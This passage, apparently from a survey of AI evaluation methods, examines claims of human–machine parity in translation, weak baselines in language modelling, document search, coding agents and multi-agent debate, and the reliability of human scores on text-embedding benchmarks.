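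Back-translation also made the task harder for the human translators because the Chinese versions of the English articles contained errors and awkward phrasing. For example, the headline "A front-row seat to the stunning architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library" was translated into Chinese with the words in the wrong order. The human translator rendered it as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and the machine produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". On items like this, the machine scored well partly because the human translation was poor.

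### The quality of the human translation

Toral and colleagues suspected that Microsoft's human translations of the English-origin texts were the work of inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. Hassan and colleagues had told the translation company they hired to work from scratch, without online tools. They reported that the translations' overlap with the output of public systems was negligible compared with that of the corrected Google translation, but nobody has settled the question.

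For their joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a second professional translation of the Chinese articles from another company, which had a native speaker polish the English. Professional raters then compared the two human translations. They clearly preferred the first for accuracy, choosing it for 64% of articles and the polished one for 27%, but showed no significant preference on fluency.

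Raters preferred the polished translation to Microsoft's output by a wide margin on fluency. On accuracy, Läubli and colleagues report no preference between the two. That holds for whole articles, where the polished translation's lead of 50% to 41% was not significant. For single sentences, however, their percentages amount to about 194 choices for the human translation and 144 for the machine, which would be significant under the sign test they used elsewhere. The first human translation had a larger lead on the accuracy of whole articles, 15 points rather than 9, and that lead was significant. A team could therefore come closer to parity by hiring a translation company that edits more freely.

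One of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, also marked the errors in 150 sentences from each translation without knowing which was which.

| Sentences with at least one error of this kind (of 150) | First human translation | Polished human translation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
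| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The polishing evidently removed content. In one sentence, executives had met "recently" in the Chinese, but the polished version omits that word.

Even the better human translation has an error in more than half of its sentences, so the machine was not being compared with perfect work. The counts also depend heavily on who marks the errors. Hassan and colleagues examined 500 sentences from the same Microsoft system and found wrong words in 7.6% of them, compared with 57% in the 2020 count. The two counts used different sentences, and the second excluded the easier texts originally written in English, but a gap that large must mostly reflect stricter marking. Hassan and colleagues also checked only the machine's output, and an error count for one translation is hard to interpret unless the same person has marked another.

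Läubli and colleagues recommend using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, asking about fluency as well as accuracy, using texts written in the source language, and not heavily editing the human translations for fluency. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one language pair, one kind of text and a few raters.

The WMT competition offers a larger test of two of these recommendations. In 2018, an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation, and the organisers warned readers not to take this as parity. The next year, they used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. The human translation then scored significantly higher than the same system, and its lead was larger when raters scored whole documents than when they scored sentences. The texts also differed from those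 used in 2018, so the changes in method may not explain the whole reversal.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Small studies often miss real differences, as the earlier power calculations showed, and so do studies with careless ratings. Parity by Microsoft's definition is therefore easier to reach when a team measures less carefully. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk noted in 2018 that readers may think "parity" means there is evidence of equivalence, which the definition does not require.

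In a sentence-level comparison, raters chose the human translation in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, or 46%, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is compatible with equal quality, but also with a clear preference for the machine translation.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
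2. They estimate the difference and its 90% confidence interval.
3. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

A 90% interval is usual because it is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one for whether the machine is worse by more than the margin and one for whether it is better by more than the margin. With this method, a small study cannot support a claim of parity, because its interval is too wide to fit within the margin.

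Hassan and colleagues published enough numbers for a rough version of this test. They ran six rounds of ratings. Three rounds covered the same sentences with nearly the same raters, and the headline scores of 69.0 and 68.5 combine only those three. The other three each covered a new set of sentences. The human translation scored higher in all of them, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If each set of sentences is counted once, the human translation leads by an average of 0.9 points. Individual ratings appear to have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and each round had about 600 ratings per translation. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the average lead runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.9 points.

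Whether this counts as equivalence depends on the margin, which nobody had set. With a margin of two points, it narrowly would. But that margin is too wide, because the same raters reliably distinguished the human translation from the corrected Google output, which scored only 1.2 points lower. With a margin of 1.2, the study establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good translations were equivalent, the researchers would have needed about 5,200 ratings of each.

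More ratings would not have fixed the other problems. The result of an equivalence test applies only to the texts, raters and question used, and half of these texts were already translations.

### What Hassan and colleagues had disclosed

Hassan and colleagues claimed less than their paper's title suggests. They wrote that parity did not mean the machine was better than people or free of errors, that it held only for a particular test set and particular human translations, and that it might not extend to other languages or subjects. They also described the competition's human translation as flawed, although a weaker human baseline would have made parity easier to claim.

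They were also stricter than usual, adding repeated rounds, several raters per sentence and complete coverage of every system to the competition's established procedure. That procedure had been designed to rank machines against each other. None of those machines used context, so rating single sentences put no system at a disadvantage. This became a problem only when the ranking included a human translator, who could use context.

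The Microsoft team also released the translations and every individual rating, so Toral and colleagues could find the effect of translated source text in the team's data. Both groups of critics credit the team for this in their papers, and Hassan commented on one of them before publication. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk add that their different result does not imply an error on either side, because they asked a different question from the Microsoft team.

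Microsoft's system was a real advance. It scored 6.7 points above the previous year's best system, and raters in the study by Toral and colleagues ranked it far ahead of Google Translate.

### Where human translations rank now

WMT has since adopted much of this advice. Source texts are now originals rather than translations, and raters see each passage within its document. For most language pairs, they use error span annotation, in which they highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

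*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. The best system overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 9 of them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14.

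A place in the top group means that no system did significantly better, which is again a failure to find a difference. Such a place is easier to get with fewer ratings. In 2024, the human translation was in the top group for English–Russian, which had about 370 ratings per system, and in the second group for English–Chinese, which had about 1,200. The evidence is firmer for pairs where the human translation missed the top group, because at least one system did significantly better.

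The fall from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 does not measure one year's progress, because the language pairs changed and the texts were harder. New pairs included English into Maasai and Bhojpuri, for which experienced translators may be harder to find. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a program to predict how difficult each text would be for machine translation, and kept the most difficult ones. This selection should have favoured human translators, which makes their weaker showing more striking. The result still depends on the translations that particular agencies delivered, which vary in quality.

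In 2024, the organisers tried to check the quality of the human translations in advance. They had GPT-4 look for errors and score the translations, with 0 for a perfect translation and −1 for a single minor error. The Russian and Hindi translations scored worst. The agency responsible for Russian improved its work after seeing the scores, but the one responsible for Hindi insisted that its translations were flawless.

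| English into | Automatic check | Group in the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.4 | 1 |
| Japanese | −1.7 | 1 |
| Ukrainian | −1.8 | 3 |
| Chinese | −2.5 | 2 |
| Russian | −2.6 | 1 |
| Hindi | −3.3 | 3 |

Months later, human raters put the Hindi translation in the third group, which confirmed the warning. They also put the Ukrainian translation there, although the check had found nothing unusual about it. An automatic check can therefore catch some bad human translations before they distort a comparison, but it can miss others.

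Some of the raters also fell short of the standard that Läubli and colleagues recommended. The organizers of the 2024 competition describe their raters as professionals, but they included university students for some language pairs and paid online workers, selected for good performance, for others.

### Texts that people can translate and most models can't

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, the Last Translation Benchmark, from texts that contributors chose because machines translate them badly. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, collected up to September 2026. For each example, a contributor writes a difficult text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. A language model then checks translations from up to ten systems against the rules. The example qualifies only if the contributor's translation passes and all but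 two of the ten systems fail. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the example and must confirm that an expert translator could have translated the text correctly.

One example is translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The nurses must be men because they hold a men's record, but the leading systems used a feminine word for "nurse", which the rule for this item forbids.

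Zouhar and colleagues scored 29 systems on 911 of the examples. With one of the six checking models, human translations passed 99.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Google Translate. The 99.8% isn't a human baseline in the usual sense, because each translator had also written the rules, and an example could enter the benchmark only if the translation passed. A true baseline would come from translators who saw only the source text and did not know which part was meant to cause errors.

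The researchers partly addressed this by asking 22 bilingual people to rate translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

| Average rating (0–100) | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human translations led the best system by 4.4 points without the rules and by 22.7 points with them. The second comparison favours the contributors because the rules list the errors that they had avoided. But the first may understate the human lead if raters overlooked errors that they would have considered serious had someone pointed them out, as with the python festival. The human lead on these texts is probably between the two figures.

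The language models that judged the translations without the rules got the order wrong. Five of the six scored GPT-5.6 Sol above the human translations, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked its own translations above them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a model can miss an error in a translation for the same reason that it would make the error itself. When the systems were given the rules in advance, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, so their main difficulty was identifying what each text required.

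The benchmark measures weaknesses rather than typical quality, as its makers say. Contributors kept only texts on which most systems failed, so the human lead doesn't show how people and systems compare on everyday translation, just as the first LAMBADA scores didn't show how well models predicted ordinary next words. WMT selected its texts less strictly, and there the best systems often matched or beat the human translations. The two results are compatible. On most texts, a leading system's translation is now as good as the one an agency delivers, but people can still find thousands of short passages that they translate correctly and nearly all systems get wrong.

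## Language modelling, document search and AI agents: gains over weak rival systems

Early language models helped speech recognisers choose between phrases that sound alike, and researchers kept reporting improvements. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, argued that much of this progress was an illusion. Researchers nearly always compared a new model with a plain trigram model, although much better simple systems had existed for years.

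### What a well-built simple model could do

A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from a training text. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in that text and "Tuesday" never follows it. The model then gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0/20, and a speech recogniser that relies on it can never output "party on Tuesday". Smoothing moves some probability from sequences that occur in the training text to sequences that don't. The best method Goodman tested, Kneser-Ney smoothing, favours words that occur after many different words. "Francisco" is a common word but nearly always follows "San", so it gets little probability after "party on", while "Tuesday" gets more.

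Two other improvements were just as well known. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four words instead of two. A cache raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the same document, since people tend to repeat words.

Goodman measured the results in perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next words, where lower is better. To calculate it for N words of test text, one multiplies the inverses of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual words, then takes the Nth root. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is its cube root, 4.

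Goodman combined six known techniques, including smoothing, 5-grams, a cache and grouping similar words. The combination cut perplexity by 50% with 100,000 words of training text, and by 41% with 284 million, compared with a trigram model that used an older kind of smoothing. A new model that beat that trigram model by 20% could therefore be far behind the existing techniques combined.

Some papers added a cache to their own model but not to the baseline. Suppose a trigram model has a perplexity of 100, a cache brings it down to 85, and a new idea brings it down to 80. The abstract can report a 20% reduction, although the new idea reduces perplexity by only 6% compared with the trigram model plus cache.

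An early neural language model shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its developers reported a perplexity about 25% below that of a trigram model. Goodman obtained their data and built stronger baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline's perplexity | Reduction by the neural network (258) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram, as in the original comparison | 348 | 26% |
| Trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 316 | 18% |
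| 6-gram with grouped words | 271 | 5% |
| Goodman's best model using the same preceding words | 254.6 | −1% |

Goodman still considered the neural result very good. The network's score came from mixing its predictions with those of the weak trigram, so a better trigram would probably have improved that score too. He called the approach very promising, and neural networks later replaced models based on counts. Comparison with a strong baseline shows what a method adds now, which can be a poor guide to how much the method will improve.

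He was less hopeful about his own combination. It cut perplexity by 38% on text without punctuation, but reduced a speech recogniser's word errors by only 8.9%. The cache, which had contributed much of the gain in perplexity, did not reduce word errors because it also stored the recogniser's mistakes.

### Equal tuning for three neural networks

By 2017, the usual baseline in language modelling was the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997. Newer designs had better published scores, but in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that researchers had tuned them more carefully than the LSTM.

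They compared the LSTM with two rivals, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. All three had the same number of adjustable parameters. An automatic tuner chose settings such as the learning rate separately for each design, running about 1,500 trials for a typical model. The table gives perplexities on two collections of text for models with about 24 million parameters (28 million for the earlier LSTM).

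| Design | Penn Treebank, best earlier score | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | Wikitext-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last place to first. All three designs improved, but the LSTM gained 10.7 points while the others gained 3 to 4. Retraining the same model with different random seeds changed its score slightly. Melis and colleagues considered a difference of 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's 1.4-point lead over NAS is small but probably real.

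Reusing settings tuned for another dataset is a seemingly reasonable shortcut that can reverse a result. Earlier researchers had used settings tuned for Penn Treebank on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with an LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3, slightly worse than that of a highway network tuned on Wikitext-2. When they tuned the LSTM on Wikitext-2 too, it beat the highway network by almost 10 points.

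On a third test, predicting the characters of a text, the LSTM performed about as well as the highway network. Melis and colleagues also could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, although they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned their design well. The evidence that the LSTM is better is therefore weaker than the evidence against the newer designs' claimed superiority.

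### Document search: many gains and no upward trend

In document search, a system receives a short query and ranks a collection of documents by relevance. The usual score is average precision. At the position of each relevant document, researchers calculate the share of documents ranked up to that point that are relevant, then average these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. Researchers then average the scores over all queries.

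Many of the standard collections come from TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US government. Because the collections stay the same, scores from different years can be compared, but few researchers did so. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered the results that two leading conferences published between 1998 and 2008. A shorter version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers. Most of these papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but scores on the general search tasks did not trend upward. Only three papers reported scores above the best system from the original TREC evaluation. Terrier, a free search program, beat all but four of the results that others published on one collection since its release in 2005.

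Honest experiments can produce this pattern. Suppose a test has 100 queries. A plain system finds the right document for 50 of them and a strong one for 70. The strong system's extra 20 are queries whose wording differs from the document's, such as "car repair" for a page about automobile maintenance. Five teams each invent a way to handle different wording, add it to the plain system and raise its score from 50 to 62. All five papers report real gains, but the strong system already answers those queries, so adding any of the five methods to it leaves its score at 70 and the best available search has not improved.

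Researchers therefore have to test whether a gain holds on a stronger system. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) added six methods for diversifying search results to 71 existing systems. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor predictor of a gain on a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse. At best, testing against several weak systems gave more confidence that a method would do no serious harm.

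Kharazmi and colleagues also found a flaw in how people read the 2009 survey. Its graphs mix results for short and long queries, and the best official scores often came from long queries, which give a system more information. When they compared only results for short queries, published results had beaten the best official score several times, and on two collections most of them had. So the claim that search did not improve for a decade is too strong, but the finding that many papers used weak baselines still holds.

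### Neural ranking

Ten years later, neural networks were fashionable in document search. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, compared two recent papers with an old method he had tuned carefully. The method first ranks documents with BM25, a formula based on how often the query's words occur. It then adds frequent words from the top results to the query and searches again.

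Lin used Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 usable queries. One paper's best neural system had an average precision of 0.2971, compared with 0.2973 for Lin's version of the old method. The other paper's best system scored 0.272, and the baseline its authors had called very strong scored 0.250. The old method scored 0.299. Lin acknowledges that the second paper's main experiments were on a different collection.

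Two papers could be exceptions, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected scores from 109 papers that had used Robust04 since 2005.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median system of 2004 | 36 | 8 |
| Best result below the median system of 2004 | 25 | 4 |
| Best result below the old method, untuned | 65 | 12 |

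The highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009. A third of the papers chose a baseline worse than the median system of 2004. Some of the papers were about speed or other aims, so a low score isn't always a failure, but that doesn't explain the choice of such weak baselines.

Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to the tuned old method. On one set of test splits, the old method alone scored 0.3033. Four of the models changed this by less than 0.004 in either direction. The fifth, DRMM, raised it to 0.3152, a statistically significant gain of 0.012. In its original paper, DRMM had gained about twice as much, 0.024 over a baseline of 0.255. These results apply to one software library's versions of the models, trained on a small amount of data.

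*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a second study, using more models and different software, confirmed the weak results. It then describes how BERT transformed the field "nearly overnight". Lin withdrew his criticism a year after making it, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), first published in a journal's December 2019 issue. He had been right about the systems he tested. BERT's gains were easier to believe because researchers by then had strong baselines to compare it with.

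### Coding agents against repeated attempts

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take a series of actions, such as writing code, running it and correcting it. By 2024, developers of coding agents were crediting their gains to planning, debugging or having the model reflect on its mistakes. Each of these methods makes extra calls to the model, which can raise accuracy on their own. If a model solves a problem on 60% of independent attempts and a test can identify a correct solution, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99% of the time.

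Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested three agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. They compared them with three simple baselines that call a model again whenever its code fails an example test:

- Retry makes up to five attempts with the same model.
- Warming does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the model's output.
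- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones.

The table shows results with GPT-4, using the version from June 2023. Escalation used GPT-4 only as its last step.

| System | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Retry | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| Reflexion (agent) | 80.2% | $8.29 |
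| LDB (agent) | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LATS (agent) | 83.5% | $360.02 |

LDB led warming by one problem out of 164 and cost more than twice as much. Reflexion and LATS did worse than a single attempt by GPT-4. With a newer version of GPT-4, warming reached 93.2%, and again no agent was significantly better. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with these three baselines on HumanEval.

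Repeated attempts work well on HumanEval because its example tests catch most wrong answers, and its problems are easy enough that one attempt usually succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues thought planning and debugging might help more on harder tasks, such as fixing reported faults in real software. More recent evidence on such tasks is mixed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reviews the HarnessTax study, in which changing the software around the model affected cost far more than success rate. The best combination in that study solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of real faults, which left little room for better software to raise the score. Another study in the review found that planning made weaker models more accurate and stronger ones cheaper to run.

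### Debate against voting at equal cost

Many questions have no tests that identify a right answer. For these questions, the simple baseline is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a majority vote like those used with human annotators. The more elaborate alternative is debate, in which several copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and revise their own.

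*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate with small language models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics problems, 6.6 on MMLU exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers on the first two tests, and it scored 2.3 points lower on the common-sense questions. If anything, matching the number of answers favours debate, because debate uses extra computation to process earlier answers in later rounds.

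The agents did correct each other during debate. Teams that mixed different agents overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, and corrections outnumbered new errors. But using the same budget for independent answers worked at least as well.

Other comparisons had mostly similar results. *PACE* (2026) re-examined three earlier studies and found that debate beat repeated sampling in only 17% to 21% of comparisons. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that repeated sampling consistently beat agent-based methods when both had the same budget. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was slightly better than voting on average, but many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

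The clearest disagreement comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), where debate beat voting by 1.3 points with similar amounts of compute. A method that combines answers from several different models beat voting by 2.7 points. Debate did best with many agents and few rounds, which makes it more like a vote. The larger gain may partly come from using different models. A vote among the same models would test this. Together, these studies suggest that most of debate's advantage over a single answer comes from producing more answers, and that any further benefit is small and depends on the design.

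A single agent can sometimes beat debate without a vote. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave one agent a larger token budget and told it to work carefully and check its answer. On a hard selection of MMLU questions, a Qwen model scored 66.7% this way using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The instructions differed as well as the budget, and similar instructions lowered another model's score on hard mathematics problems from 24.7% to 18.7%, so this baseline also needs tuning.

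### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both systems should learn from the same data. Search companies can train neural rankers on records of what millions of users clicked, and Lin accepts that this may produce impressive gains. But if the older system has no access to those records, the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the data. The test conditions must also match, as the mixture of short and long queries showed.

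Researchers should put equal effort into tuning both systems on the dataset in question. Lin suspects that they often neglect this because a better baseline makes their own gain look smaller. Giving each system the same number of trials is a reasonable start, although a design with more settings may need more trials to reach its best score. Melis and colleagues recommend that researchers report when a design works well only within a narrow range of settings. Papers should also give more than a baseline's name, because at least half a dozen different formulas are called BM25.

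Computing resources are harder to equalise because they can be measured in several ways. Melis and colleagues fixed the number of parameters, while the debate studies counted answers or computation. Someone choosing a product needs to know the price. Kapoor and colleagues criticise a chart from the company Mistral that used active parameters, those a model uses to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. The chart made one of Mistral's models appear to cost about the same as a rival, but a cloud provider charged twice as much for Mistral's model. Prices change, however, so researchers studying methods may prefer to report computation. Plotting accuracy against price or computation at several budgets is more informative than a single pair of scores.

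Tuning a system also costs money. Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find shorter prompts for a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. The shorter prompts cut its running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,300 questions. Comparisons for small projects therefore need to include that initial expense, which is mostly negligible for a heavily used product.

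Finally, the rival should be up to date. Kharazmi and colleagues conclude that a new search method has to beat the state of the art, and Lin regards a well-tuned simple system as only the minimum. Old failures can make current systems look worse than they are, as happened with SQuAD, and anyone citing the 2018 results on neural ranking after BERT would make the same mistake. An old design can still be a current rival if researchers build it with current techniques. The LSTM that won in 2017 used two recent training improvements, and removing either one raised its perplexity by 5 to 6 points. A new design compared with a similar-sized LSTM from 2014, which had a perplexity of 78.4, would have got credit for three years of improvements that worked just as well on the old design.

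## Text embeddings: human scores where the labels are in doubt

Many search systems now match queries to documents with text embeddings. A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

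If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers.

The main benchmark for embedding models is MTEB, a collection of 58 datasets introduced by Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022). Researchers still use it, for example in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026). It had no human scores for its first three years, partly because people can't write down an embedding and partly because the benchmark is so large. Its search tasks can involve millions of documents, and one of its sorting tasks has more than 700,000 entries.

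El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *HUME* by having people do the tasks the embeddings are used for, on small samples from 16 of the datasets. They replaced search with reranking, which only requires ordering a short list of candidates.

| Task | Embedding model | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A simple classifier learns from the embeddings of labelled texts, then labels new ones | Choose a label | Accuracy |
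| Clustering | A program sorts the embeddings into as many groups as there are categories | Sort the texts into groups | V-measure |
| Reranking | Orders documents by similarity to a query | Mark each document as relevant or not | Average precision |
| Similarity | Computes the cosine for two texts | Rate the pair from 0 to 5 | Rank correlation with the gold ratings |

The models have two advantages over people. In classification, they get labelled examples, 8 to 16 per label according to *MMTEB* (2025), an extended version of the benchmark. In clustering, the program is given the number of categories. People had only written instructions, which El Assadi and colleagues based on the datasets' original papers because detailed guidelines were often not public.

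### Three annotators and thirteen models

Each task had between 20 and 50 items. Two people annotated the English tasks, and one person annotated each task in Arabic, Danish, Norwegian or Russian. The three annotators were all co-authors of the paper, men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language processing and native or near-native command of the languages they worked in. None of them saw the gold labels.

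People averaged 77.6 over the 26 combinations of dataset and language, which placed them fourth overall. The best of the 13 embedding models, Jasper, averaged 80.1. People beat every model on only four of the 26 combinations, all in languages other than English.

It is not clear how the researchers combined two people's answers in classification. The two annotators agreed on 62.2% of the items in a test of tweet sentiment. Even if they were right whenever they agreed, and one of them was right whenever they didn't, their average accuracy would be 81.1% (62.2 + 37.8 / 2). The reported human score is 84.4%, so it can't be their average.

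Results differ widely between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. El Assadi and colleagues also gave nine large language models, including GPT-5, the annotators' instructions for every task except clustering. The models' scores help explain some of these differences.

| Task | Items | People | Agreement between people | Best embedding model | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arXiv papers | 30 | 49.2 | −0.001 | 84.6 | – |
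| Emotion in tweets | 48 | 45.8 | 0.39 | 75.4 | 29.2–43.1 |
| Sentiment, English | 40 | 77.5 | 0.24 | 95.5 | 93.0–100 |
| Similarity, Arabic | 30 | 67.5 | One person only | 40.9 | 35.3–57.1 |

The agreement figures are corrected for chance.

### Sorting research papers

In the first task, people sorted 30 research papers from the online archive arXiv into groups by topic. Their agreement was no better than chance. El Assadi and colleagues blame the task, since many papers belong to several fields. For example, a paper on learning from sound and video together could go with computer vision, audio processing or machine learning.

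The gold labels come from the categories people chose when they filed the papers. A paper can have several categories, but Muennighoff and colleagues used only the first. In MTEB, some sets of papers are also labelled by broad field, such as mathematics, and others by specialism, such as algebraic geometry. An annotator who doesn't know which level applies can sort the papers sensibly and still score badly.

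The agreement measure, the adjusted Rand index, also falls when one annotator sorts more finely than another. Suppose one person sorts 30 papers into three fields of ten, and another splits each field into five pairs. They don't contradict each other, but the index is only 0.15. If the second person puts every paper in its own group, the index is exactly 0. Without knowing how many groups each annotator made, we can't tell whether they disagreed about the papers or only about how finely to sort them.

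The human score is just as hard to interpret. V-measure combines h, the degree to which each group contains a single category, with c, the degree to which each category stays in a single group:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

V-measure isn't corrected for chance, which matters when there are few items. If the 30 papers came from five equal categories, someone who put every paper in its own group would score 64 (h = 1, c = log 5 / log 30 = 0.47). With ten equal categories, they would score 81. Nobody reported a trivial baseline like this. The reported human score of 49.2 is the average of two annotators' scores, 35.3 and 63.2, and is far from both.

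The best model's score of 84.6 should also be treated with caution. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained the embedding model NV-Embed partly on arXiv categories, but it scored only 55.8 on MTEB's full version of this task. Scores on HUME's 30 papers are therefore probably much higher than they would be on the full dataset, either because those papers were easier to sort or because V-measure tends to be higher on small samples.

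### Naming the emotion in a tweet

The emotion task has six labels: anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. The two annotators agreed on the label for 52.1% of the tweets. El Assadi and colleagues argue that the models' higher scores probably come from reproducing arbitrary labels rather than from understanding emotions better. They compare the human score of 45.8 with a model score of 87.1, but 87.1 is Jasper's average over four English classification tasks. Jasper scored 75.4 on this dataset, so it led the human score by about 30 points rather than 41.

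A 30-point lead is still too large to be explained by which 48 tweets were chosen, even allowing for sampling error in both scores. But that lead is not typical. Seven of the 13 models scored below people, and only Jasper and a related model, Stella, scored above the human confidence interval of 32.6 to 59.7.

Jasper's training is a likely reason. In *Jasper and Stella*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained it to imitate the embeddings of two other models, Stella and NV-Embed. Lee and colleagues had trained NV-Embed on labelled tweets from the emotion dataset's training set of 16,000, leaving out tweets that closely resembled test tweets. Jasper could therefore have picked up the labelling pattern indirectly.

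NV-Embed scored 93.4% on the full emotion test of 2,000 tweets, so the labels must follow a pattern in the text. The large language models, which had instructions but no labelled examples, all scored below people. Knowing the pattern seems to matter more here than being good at reading emotions. Much the same happened with the Quora question pairs in GLUE, where the instructions also didn't make clear how to label the pairs.

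### A real scheme or an arbitrary pattern

The labelling scheme may be sensible but unfamiliar to the annotators. For instance, it might have a rule for tweets that express two emotions, such as one by a writer who was anxious all day and then relieved. If the annotators never learned such rules, the human score is too low and the models' lead reflects their training, but the dataset could still be a reasonable test for anyone who knows the rules.

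The pattern could also be consistent but have little to do with emotion. In one tweet labelled "joy", the writer feels cheated because they are supporting the family while another person plays games for hours. Another tweet, about feeling shame "in a strange way", is labelled "surprise". These labels would make sense if they depended on single words such as "supporting" and "strange". Two examples prove little, but a system could learn label noise of this kind.

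El Assadi and colleagues did not run an experiment that could separate these explanations. One possible design has three parts:

1. Recruit new annotators and give them all the same instructions. Show half of them 96 labelled tweets as well, 16 for each emotion, which is the most that MTEB's classifier gets.
2. Test both groups on the same new tweets. About 200 would be enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 46% to 60%, apart from differences between the people.
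3. Ask other people, who have seen no labels, whether each gold label is a reasonable reading of the tweet.

If the trained group does much better and the outside readers accept the labels, the dataset has a real labeling scheme that HUME's annotators were never taught. If the trained group improves but the readers reject many of the labels, people have learned an arbitrary pattern, as the models did. If training doesn't help, either learning the pattern takes far more than 96 examples or people can't see it.

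Researchers could also test the models by rewriting tweets so that the meaning changes but the suspicious word stays, much as Srikanth and Rudinger did with SNLI items. For the arXiv papers, they could give annotators the list of categories and ask them to assign each paper to one. If agreement rose sharply, the earlier disagreement was mostly due to annotators not being told how to sort the papers.

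### A human lead on Arabic news

On Arabic similarity, the human score was 67.5 and the best model's was 40.9. El Assadi and colleagues think the models lack cultural and contextual knowledge. However, the human score comes from one person rating 30 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from 41.7 to 83.3.

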